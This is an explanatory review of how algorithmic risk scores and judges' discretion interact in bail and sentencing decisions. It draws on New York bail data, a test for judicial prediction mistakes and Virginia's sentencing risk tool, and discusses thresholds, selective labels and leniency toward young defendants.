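# How risk assessment scores and human discretion combine when the score advises and a person decides

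## What a risk score can change in a person's decision

A risk score is a number or level that ranks people by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. In criminal courts, that outcome is usually a new arrest or a missed court date, while child welfare agencies use scores that predict abuse or neglect. In the United States, judges see risk scores when they set bail and sentence defendants, and parole boards see them too. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found every state had at least one such tool in its criminal justice system.

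Risk scores are usually put to what researchers call advisory use, in which a judge or caseworker considers the score along with the rest of the case and then decides. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point out that most earlier studies implicitly assumed that algorithms would replace human discretion. They argue that a score's effect depends on how it enters the objective of the person using it. An objective is what that person is trying to achieve, expressed as the weight they give to avoiding each kind of mistake and to other aims, such as mercy.

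A risk score might correct a judge's estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It might also make the judge care more about that risk, or worry more about being blamed for a mistake. These different effects can lead to the same decision.

### From checklist to recommendation

The typical risk assessment tool is a weighted checklist, which is simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on criminal justice and found that most tools in use rest on old-fashioned statistics. They could identify only one working system built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

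The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because its point values are public. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Its designers analyzed about 750,000 past cases to choose its nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an organization that helps courts adopt the tool, explains how the scores are calculated. Suppose a 21-year-old is arrested for a nonviolent offense while another charge is pending, and has one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. On the scale for new arrests, the defendant gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. A conversion table turns these 7 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. At 23, the same person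 would have 5 points and a score of 4. A separate scale for missed court dates uses different weights and gives no points for age, and the defendant scores 4 on it.

A PSA score of 4 mostly means that the person ranks above the 3s and below the 5s. In the places where researchers built and first tested the PSA, about 90 percent of people with a 1 on both scales came back to court and stayed out of trouble. But APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a court adopting the tool will not know its own success rates until it has collected local data. A judge who sees a 4 therefore still has to estimate the probability that the person will fail. The ranking is also far from perfect. A standard measure called AUC gives the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to fail above a random person who does not, with 0.5 equivalent to a coin flip. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi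 cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73.

Many systems then cut the points into levels. Kentucky's earlier checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, with up to 5 rated low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Court officers told the judge the level over the phone, but not the points. So a judge would hear "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points or 13, but "high" for one with 14.

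A risk score becomes a recommendation to the judge only when someone adds a rule that links scores to actions, such as "release if low or moderate risk". Choosing that rule requires a value judgement, because data cannot determine whether, for example, a 35 percent chance of rearrest should count as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cutoff normative rather than empirical. Albright likewise points out that identical predictions are consistent with many different recommendations.

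The PSA separates scoring from advice. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the assessment recommends neither release nor detention. In each jurisdiction, a team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff draws up a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. A table lists the conditions for each level, such as monthly check-ins. The team also has to decide what to do when it thinks the scores are wrong. For example, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and many jurisdictions advise the judge to consider stricter conditions anyway. Two counties could therefore score the same defendant identically and give the judge different advice.

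### Four arrangements

Albright lays out the possible systems along a line, from the least reliance on an algorithm to the most:

1. **No score.** The official decides without any algorithmic information.
2. **Score only.** The official sees a prediction and decides what to make of it.
3. **Score with recommendation.** The official sees the prediction and a suggested action, and may depart from it.
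4. **Rule alone.** A rule based on the score makes the decision.

Claims that "algorithms beat judges" come from comparing judges' decisions made without a score with the decisions the rule would make alone. Researchers usually have to simulate the rule on past cases, which measures the effect of replacing the judge. Studies of advisory use compare judges who have no score with judges who have either a score alone or a score and a recommendation. These studies often cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation because jurisdictions tend to introduce both at once. Albright's study compares a score alone with a score and a recommendation, using Kentucky bail cases in which judges already had the score when the state added the recommendation.

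A result about one of these pairs does not carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool may outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when its output is given to them as advice, because they may disregard it.

Replacing human decision-makers with scores remains mostly hypothetical, partly because a person is legally supposed to make the decision. In Wisconsin, the governing case is the state Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its weights secret. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime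 and Loomis's history. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores. That may well be true, but nobody can check it from one case, and requiring judges to state other reasons does not show how much the score influenced them.

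### The threshold

Bail is the clearest example of what a score could change. If we leave money aside, the judge either releases a defendant until trial or detains them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe the two possible mistakes. One is needless detention of a person who would have returned to court and committed no crime, which has cost c_I. The other is a release that ends in misconduct, meaning a new crime or a missed court date, which has cost c_II.

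Let p be the judge's own estimate of the chance of misconduct. Release goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_II. Detention turns out needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_I. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost down should detain when p × c_II is larger than (1 − p) × c_I, which rearranges to:

p > c_I / (c_I + c_II)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and the judge takes the cautious action when the believed risk is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

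If a needless detention counts as a harm of 1 and a bad release as a harm of 3, the threshold for detention is a 0.25 chance of misconduct. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant's chance is 0.20 and, without a score, would release them. A score can change this decision to detention in two ways.

| | Believed risk | c_I | c_II | Threshold | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Decision |
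|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.20 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Release |
| Score raises the believed risk | 0.30 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Detain |
| Score raises the cost of a bad release | 0.20 | 1 | 6 | 1/7 (about 0.14) | 1.20 | 0.80 | Detain |

If the score raises the believed risk to 0.30, it works through the belief channel, and the judge applies the same standard as before. If the believed risk stays at 0.20 but the judge's cost of a bad release rises to 6, the score works through the objective channel, and the judge becomes stricter without changing their view of the defendant. This could happen if the judge expects more blame for a bad release when the defendant has a high-risk label. A low-risk label may reduce the blame a judge expects, which lowers c_II and raises the threshold.

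When a defendant with a high score is detained, the court file looks the same whether the score changed the judge's expectations or the judge's preferences. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes the general problem for economists that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski proposes measuring expectations directly by asking people for probabilities.

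The ambiguity remains even when many cases are pooled. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) discusses an earlier experiment in which 83 law students passed mock sentences. Those who saw a risk score gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. This would be expected if the score had changed the students' estimates of risk, but also if they had kept their estimates and started giving risk more weight. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs either to know people's risk estimates as well as their decisions, or to have a setting in which the information stayed the same and something else about the score changed.

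If an accurate score changes judges' beliefs, it helps them get closer to what they were already trying to do. If it changes their objective instead, it changes the standard for locking people up, possibly without any legislature or court having chosen the new one. Green and Chen regard a systematic change of this sort as a shift in public policy.

### Whose costs, and which aims

The formula requires a value for each of the two costs, and people disagree widely about those values. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) used a survey in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* to compare the harm of time in jail with the harm of being a crime victim. They concluded that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. Their conclusion implies a large c_I and a threshold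 far above 0.25.

The consequences for the judge may favor the opposite decision. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that a judge faces larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Part of the reason, in Albright's model, is that the public can see a failed release, but nobody can show that a person in jail would have stayed out of trouble. So c_I and c_II each have at least two versions, society's and the judge's own, and a score could change the judge's version without changing society's.

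Judges' decisions also serve aims that have nothing to do with predicting misconduct. Bail law protects the defendant's liberty. Sentencing serves retribution and deterrence as well as rehabilitation and the confinement of dangerous people, which is why the Wisconsin court called risk tools a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. Some aims conflict directly with the score. Youth raises the predicted risk, but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame.

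Suppose the judge counts detaining a very young defendant as 0.5 worse than detaining an older one, whatever the defendant would have done if released. The threshold for detaining very young defendants rises from 0.25 to (1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.375. The judge now releases a 19-year-old at a believed risk of 0.30 and detains a 40-year-old at the same risk. An analyst who assumes that the judge cares only about risk will conclude that the judge misjudged the 19-year-old's risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors in this way.

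### Private information and missing outcomes

The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the person has information the score does not use. McLaughlin and Spiess call this private information, such as what a judge learns from a defendant answering questions in court. Judges who use the PSA typically also know the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and details of the defendant's work, housing and family, none of which adds points to the score. The score is based on patterns from far more cases than any judge could remember, so in principle the two together should do better than either alone.

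A courtroom is full of cues, some of them worthless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish informative signs that the tool does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, in which they include demeanor and the judge's own fatigue. I doubt that judges can reliably tell the two apart in the few minutes a bail decision often takes. A judge who departs from a recommendation (an override) may therefore be acting on real information, on noise, or on an aim such as mercy. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool is not sensitive to.

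Comparing outcomes with the score's predictions would help show whether overrides contain real information, but pretrial misconduct can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions under study determine which outcomes are observed.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those, or 20 percent, miss court or commit a crime. The other 40 wait in jail. If the judge detained those 40 because of real warning signs, perhaps 18 of them would have done the same, and releasing all 100 would have led to 30 failures. If the judge's reasons had nothing to do with risk, about 8 of the 40 would have failed, for a total of 20. The court's records are the same in both cases. To know how a rule would have done in the judge's place, researchers have to estimate what those 40 people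 would have done if released.

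## New York City bail: what a study of replacement measures

The best-known attempt to estimate how a rule would have done in the judge's place is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a working paper whose final version came out in 2018. It uses data on arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a bail decision. The researchers set aside roughly a quarter of these cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689.

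Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants. The study counts the rest as detained, including those who stayed in jail because they could not pay the bail the judge had set. Of those released, 15.2 percent missed a court date and 25.8 percent were arrested again.

New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained their main algorithm to predict missed court dates, which they call "crime" for convenience when they report the New York results. In those results, the much-quoted finding that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter refers to missed court dates.

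The judges also had a release recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on six items such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a job or school place. The study therefore compares a rule based on a new score with judges who already had a simple recommendation, though they seem to have given it only modest weight.

### What the algorithm predicts

The algorithm estimates the probability that a defendant will miss court, based on the current charge, the criminal record (including past missed court dates) and age. It does not use race. The algorithm is built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has missed court before, and predicts how often people in each resulting group will miss court. The method, gradient boosting, adds together many small trees and fits each new one to the errors left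 by the previous trees.

On cases it was not trained on, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.707, within the range for ordinary pretrial checklists. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that AUC cannot show whether an algorithm would improve on judges. An excellent algorithm could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, and a poor one would help if they released people at random.

The first sign of a problem was that judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. The algorithm put their chance of missing court at 62.6 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released did miss court.

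The judges may have misread the risk, or they may have known it and had a very high threshold for detention. A judge with a threshold of 0.6 only has to think a needless detention is 1.5 times as bad as a missed court date, which is not an unusual view. Release decisions alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the researchers looked at how judges differ.

### Strict and lenient judges

Bail cases in New York go largely to whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the strictest released about 61 percent.

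Stricter judges departed from the algorithm's ranking when they chose which additional defendants to detain. If they had followed it and simply had a lower threshold, the extra people detained would have been the riskiest of those whom a lenient judge releases. The second most lenient group of judges could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from there. The others were spread across the rest of the risk range.

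The same comparison avoids the problem of selective labels. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, because court records show what all of them did. The algorithm then "detains" more of them, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, until it has detained as many people as a stricter group of judges. It never releases anyone whom a judge detained, so no outcome has to be guessed.

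All the figures below are relative to the most lenient group.

| Group of judges | Extra people detained per 1,000 defendants | Fall in missed court dates | Extra detentions the algorithm needs for the same fall | Fall if the algorithm detains as many as the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 66 | 9.9% | 28 | 20.1% |
| Third | 96 | 13.7% | 42 | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 135 | 20.6% | 68 | 34.9% |
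| Strictest | 223 | 30.7% | 112 | 49.8% |

So the algorithm needs about half as many extra detentions as the judges, or fewer, to get the same improvement in court attendance.

This would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at reading people, because the algorithm starts from their decisions and its results would reflect their skill. To check, the researchers trained a separate model only on defendants released by the lenient group and used it to predict what the stricter judges' released defendants would do. The predictions were about right, whereas they would have been too low if the lenient judges had been screening out bad risks by signs that the data do not record.

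### The simulated rule

The main figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks every defendant by risk and releases the lowest-risk people first. Out of 10,000 defendants, the judges detained about 2,640, and about 1,130 of the others missed court. If the algorithm detained the same number of people, about 850 would miss court, a fall of 24.7 percent. If the same number missed court as under the judges, it would detain only about 1,530 people, a fall of about 42 percent.

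These are alternatives, and a city could not have both in full. It could choose any point in between.

This rule releases some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have missed court. They assumed the rate would match that of released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. In the earlier example of 100 defendants with the same score, this means assuming that 8 of the 40 in jail would have failed, rather than 18. The assumption is too optimistic if judges detain people because of real warning signs.

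Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with more pessimistic assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges would have detained. If these people were three times as likely to miss court as the algorithm predicted, the rule would still cut missed court dates by 18 percent, or detentions by 29 percent. If all of them would have missed court, the working paper puts the gains at 14 and 19 percent, although the rates printed beside those figures imply gains closer to 7 and 11 percent. Some gain remains in either case, largely because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom the judges released and whose outcomes are known.

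New York does not seem to be a special case. In data on about 151,000 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The same kind of rule cut these failures by 18.8 percent or detentions by 24.5 percent.

### Omitted payoffs

An advantage of the simulation is that nobody has to decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. If the rule detains the same number of people and fewer miss court, it does better at any ratio of c_I to c_II.

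But this holds only if the two costs are the same for every defendant. A judge who cares about something else may have good reason to detain the lower-risk of two defendants. An algorithm may therefore beat judges on the outcome it predicts while doing worse on other things that matter to them, which Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They say it would be foolish to conclude from better predictions of reoffending that an algorithm could improve sentencing. They chose bail because the law gives the judge a much narrower task.

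The researchers found no sign that judges were accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violence, a concern that goes beyond what the law asks them to consider. At the judges' own release rate, the rule trained on missed court dates also reduced new arrests by 11 percent and arrests for violent crime by 15 percent. A rule trained instead on murder, rape and robbery cut arrests for those crimes by 57 percent and still did slightly better than the judges on court attendance.

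Judges might also be trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 percent of the people detained by judges and 90.1 percent of those detained under the rule, with the Black share rising from 57.3 to 59.8 percent. Requiring the rule to match the judges' figures for each group barely reduced its benefit, and missed court dates still fell by 24.6 percent. When the rule had to lower the minority share of the jail population to 82 percent, the minority share of all defendants, missed court dates fell by 23 percent.

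To account for the possibility that full jails force judges to release risky people, the researchers required the rule to match the release rate in each borough and quarter, and the gains were similar. Judges released many high-risk people without requiring them to pay anything, which cannot be explained by mistakes about what bail a defendant could afford.

None of these checks concerns age, which is central to Stevenson and Doleac's objection. They found that Virginia judges were systematically lenient to young defendants at sentencing, and they expect reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults to influence bail decisions too, even though prevention is supposed to be the only reason for detention. They name the New York study among those that may have overstated the gains from an algorithm.

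The earlier example of a judge who is reluctant to detain the young shows how this could happen. The judge gives a failure a weight of 3, a needless detention a weight of 1, and any detention of a very young person an additional 0.5. The threshold for detention is therefore a risk of 0.25 for most defendants and 0.375 for very young ones. Suppose the judge correctly estimates a 19-year-old's risk at 0.35 and a 40-year-old's at 0.28, and so releases the first and detains the second. A rule that detained only the higher-risk defendant would instead detain the 19-year-old and release the 40-year-old.

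| | Expected failures | Expected cost by the judge's own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release the 19-year-old, detain the 40-year-old | 0.35 | 1.05 + 0.72 = 1.77 |
| Rule: detain the 19-year-old, release the 40-year-old | 0.28 | (0.65 + 0.50) + 0.84 = 1.99 |

The simulation would show 20 percent fewer failures with no extra detention, but the judge, who made no prediction errors, would think the swap made things worse.

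It is unclear how much of the New York gain is of this kind. A simple linear summary of the algorithm's predictions puts a 20-year-old's risk about 6 percentage points above that of a 40-year-old with the same charge and record. Whether leniency toward the 20-year-old should count against the judge depends on the standard. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, and by that standard the gain is real.

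Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Detaining people in the order given by this "predicted judge" worked better than the judges' actual decisions. It took 47 extra detentions per 1,000 defendants to get the same fall in missed court dates that the second most lenient group of judges got with 66. This result is harder to attribute to sympathy for the young, because the predicted judge should be as lenient to young people as the real judges are on average. It leaves out only whatever else moved a judge in a particular case. The researchers conclude that these unrecorded factors were mostly noise, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance.

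That is probably the most damaging evidence against the judges in the study, but some may have shown mercy for reasons missing from the data. The researchers had no information on defendants' jobs or families, so a judge who releases a high-risk parent to look after children at home will also look noisy.

### Testing for mistakes with fewer assumptions

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks what must be true before anyone can say that a judge made prediction mistakes. The argument in Rambachan (2022), a draft of the same paper, begins with a negative result. Any pattern of decisions is consistent with some set of preferences if every characteristic of a defendant may directly affect how much the judge minds each kind of mistake, or if nothing is assumed about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

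A test therefore requires assuming that some characteristics affect the judge's decision only through the judge's belief about the defendant's risk, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, a judge might treat defendants of different races differently out of prejudice, but care about past missed court dates only as a sign of future ones. The researcher also needs limits on how many of the detained defendants would have failed if released, which come from the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

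The earlier example can show how the limits work. A judge released 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 of the 60 failed. If a more lenient judge released 90 of 100 such defendants and 18 of them failed, the total for the 100 could be at most 28, even if the other 10 would all have failed. So at most 16 of the 40 people the first judge detained, or 40 percent, would have failed.

Suppose the first judge also releases a group of defendants of the same race but with worse records, and half of them miss court. The judge has then released people with a 50 percent failure rate while detaining people whose rate was at most 40 percent. If only race can directly affect the judge's threshold, no threshold fits both decisions, whatever the judge may have noticed in the courtroom, so the judge must have been wrong about the risk.

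Rambachan applied this test to individual New York judges, using cases from the same years as the earlier study. According to Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that all judges had the same private information and the same preferences, and that these preferences did not vary with the defendant's characteristics. His test lets both preferences and private information differ from judge to judge. At least 20 percent of the judges failed it. The published version keeps this estimate, and Courthouse News quotes it in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* as a finding about "misconduct risk".

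The figure is a minimum because judges who pass the test may still be making mistakes that the limits are too loose to reveal. But a judge can also fail because the exclusion restriction is wrong. If judges are lenient to young people and the researcher assumes that age matters only as a sign of risk, the leniency will look like error. The researcher can avoid this by comparing defendants of the same age as well as the same race, but this makes the test weaker. Rambachan reports that the finding holds under a range of exclusion restrictions.

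The mistakes were concentrated among the predictably safest and the predictably riskiest defendants. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were, which fits the earlier finding that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent.

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test. To score the results, he combined the rates of missed court dates and detention into one measure of social welfare, tried different weights for the two, and made the least favorable assumption about the missing outcomes. Letting the algorithm decide only the cases at the two ends of the range, where the mistakes were, never did worse than the judges and improved the measure by up to 20 percent. Letting it decide every case did better than the judges at some weights and as much as 25 percent worse at others. This result is much less favorable to full replacement than the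 first study's, even though it concerns judges already known to make mistakes.

### When the judge keeps the decision

All these simulations assume that the algorithm's decision is final, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. They expected courts to use such a tool as an aid, but assumed full compliance because they could not tell from the data what judges would do with its advice. The real gains might be smaller if judges overrode the tool badly, or larger if they overrode it well. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a trial could settle the question.

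Their figures therefore measure how much improvement is available if reducing missed court dates and detention is the right objective. No judge sees the new score in the simulation, so the simulation provides no evidence about whether the score would correct judges' estimates of risk or change their thresholds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that giving judges risk assessments has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

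The working paper includes one piece of evidence about advice, from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues use this as a further check for omitted payoffs. They argue that judges who were already making the best decisions by their own standards would have ignored the guidelines.

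That inference holds only if the guidelines did not change those standards. A judge who used to release people with steady jobs and children at home might stop once doing so meant departing from a written guideline, because a release that went wrong would then be harder to defend.

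## Virginia sentencing: judges with aims the score does not contain

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores at felony sentencing but still let the judges decide the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac used the state's records to study the results. Virginia is a good test of their argument that a score's effect depends on its user's objective, because judges consider punishment and mercy as well as preventing crime when they sentence.

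The study appeared as a working paper in 2019 and, after revision, as a journal article in 2024. The numbers below come from the working paper unless the text calls them published, in which case they come from the article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023).

### Two tools with opposite purposes

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk assessment in sentencing, the state turned to these tools to avoid a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system. It hoped to free up beds by keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison.

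The state's sentencing commission built a checklist from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and introduced it statewide on July 1, 2002. The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Points depend on the offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times before adds 9.

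The checklist covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The commission chose a cutoff meant to identify the 25 percent with the lowest risk. Defendants who score below it get a recommendation for diversion, which means probation or another alternative to incarceration, though for someone facing prison it can also mean a shorter term in jail.

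The judge sees the recommendation as a ticked box on the cover sheet, labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score is further back in the paperwork, with no estimate of the chance of reoffending. Judges may depart from the guidelines, but they must give a written reason. Diverting a defendant whose box is ticked counts as following the guidelines. The tick therefore gives the judge some information about risk and makes leniency easier to justify.

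A separate tool for sex offenders had started a year earlier. The commission built it from 579 past cases to predict a new arrest for a sex offense or another crime against a person within five years. A score that reaches one of three cutoffs raises the top of the recommended sentence range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and no score lowers the range.

Prosecutors influence these sentences too. About 88 percent of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. Stevenson and Doleac refer to "judges" for brevity, but their results also reflect prosecutors' choices.

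### What a tick in the box did

Their first method, regression discontinuity, compares nonviolent defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but only the first gets the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac checked that the groups also matched on age, race, gender, offense and record, because they might not have matched if officials had been adjusting points to get favored defendants under the cutoff. A sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff should therefore be the effect of the recommendation.

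Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The published estimate of the reduction is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

Either channel could have produced the jump. A judge who reads only the cover sheet may think a defendant with a tick is much safer than one without, even if their scores differ by a single point. Or the judge may think both pose the same risk and prefer to be lenient where the guidelines allow it.

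Sentences also changed far from the cutoff. The state has no scores for people sentenced before adoption, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated those scores from other information in the files. After adoption, sentences rose about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell about 7 percent for the safest fifth, both relative to the middle fifth.

Still, judges diverted only 44 percent of defendants with a tick recommending diversion, and 16 percent of those without one. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, describes judges' use of the tool as highly variable. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of the judges always or almost always considered the result, while 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the tool to going to a psychic.

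The tool's influence also faded. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and after that it was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Judges may have paid less attention once the tool was no longer new, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

### No fewer people behind bars

The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how sentencing changed after the tool was adopted for defendants who were eligible for a score and for those who were not. If the incarceration rate fell by 3 percentage points in both groups, something other than the tool probably caused the fall, and the estimated effect would be zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Their trends were similar before adoption, which supports this assumption.

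Before Virginia adopted the tool, about 79 percent of eligible defendants went to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that adoption raised this share by 0.3 percentage points and lengthened sentences by 3 percent. The published estimates are 1 point and 4 percent. None of these estimates can be reliably distinguished from zero, so the tool apparently did not achieve its goal of reducing incarceration.

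This is possible because judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, which the guidelines did not recommend. If a third of defendants have a tick and their incarceration rate falls by 6 points, a rise of 3 points among the other two-thirds would cancel out that fall.

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that moving prison time from safer people to riskier ones reduced crime, although in principle it still should. In the working paper, the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 1 percentage point. The published appendix has 18 estimates, which use different periods and definitions of reoffending. Only four show a fall, and the largest is 0.3 percentage points.

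### Youth as a reason for mercy

Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is that judges were pursuing other aims. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion, with or without a tick. In the published figures, young defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter than older defendants', even after adjusting for the judge and for a second estimate of risk.

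Leniency toward the young has a long history, and every state has a separate justice system for juveniles. The usual argument is that young people are less to blame because they are more impulsive and more easily led. Many of them will also grow out of crime.

*Assessing Risk* describes a theory that would justify such leniency, Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism". It holds that what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on the sentence, and that risk can count only below that limit. Suppose a theft deserves at most 12 months for a 40-year-old, but at most 6 for a 20-year-old who is less to blame. A judge could raise the 20-year-old's sentence to 6 months because of a high score, but no further. A judge who holds this view could fully believe the score and still refuse to impose a longer sentence.

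The judges' leniency toward young defendants could also be a prediction mistake. The tool adds points for youth, so if a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same score, the older one usually has a worse record. A judge who looked only at records, without realizing how strongly age predicts crime, would treat the 20-year-old more leniently. Stevenson and Doleac think this explanation is unlikely given the long tradition of mercy for the young, but they had no measure of what the judges believed.

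The results for women give some support to the view that judges have aims the score does not contain. The score adds points for being male, so a woman with the same score as a man usually has a worse record. A judge who looked only at records would be harsher on her, yet judges were more lenient toward women. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may hesitate to separate mothers from their children.

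Judges might also have had private information about risk. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score with machine learning and checked whether it predicted which defendants judges would divert. It did not, once they accounted for the official score and the guideline sentence. But the second score also used recorded facts, so it could not pick up what a judge learned from watching a defendant in court.

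Leniency toward young defendants cannot explain every override either. Judges refused diversion to 56 percent of the defendants with a tick. Most of those refused must have been 23 or older, since under-23s made up only about a quarter of eligible defendants and were less likely than older people to get a tick. In those cases, judges may have thought the crime deserved jail, or may have had nowhere suitable to send the person, or both. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk defendants in counties that offer alternatives such as mental health treatment.

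### If judges had followed every recommendation

Adopting the risk assessment tool made sentencing harsher for young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that, relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences became about 12 percent longer.

The third method is a simulation of what would have happened if judges had fully complied with the tool. It replaces the real sentences as follows:

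1. Defendants below the cutoff get no jail or prison time.
2. Defendants above the cutoff get the sentence that a model predicts from their score and guideline sentence alone, so age, race and gender matter only through those two numbers.
3. Defendants without a score keep their actual sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the comparison by age. If judges had fully complied, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, nearly four times the actual increase. Young defendants' sentences would have lengthened by about 45 percent relative to those of older defendants according to the paper's main table, or by 53 percent according to its introduction.

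The published appendix tries four versions of full compliance. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Sentence for defendants below the cutoff | Sentence for defendants above it | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | As the judge decided | −19.3 | +12.1 |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines called for prison | As the judge decided | −7.3 | +7.6 |
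| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines called for prison | Average for the same score and guideline sentence | +4.7 | +11.4 |
| No jail or prison | Average for the same score and guideline sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 |

In the first version, nobody gets a harsher sentence than the judge gave, but the gap between young and old still widens because older defendants get most of the extra diversions. A relative increase for the young therefore does not always mean that more young people would go to jail. The last two versions produce more incarceration than would be expected from the first two, presumably because an average sentence is almost never zero. Nearly everyone above the cutoff goes to jail in them, including the 16 percent whom judges had diverted.

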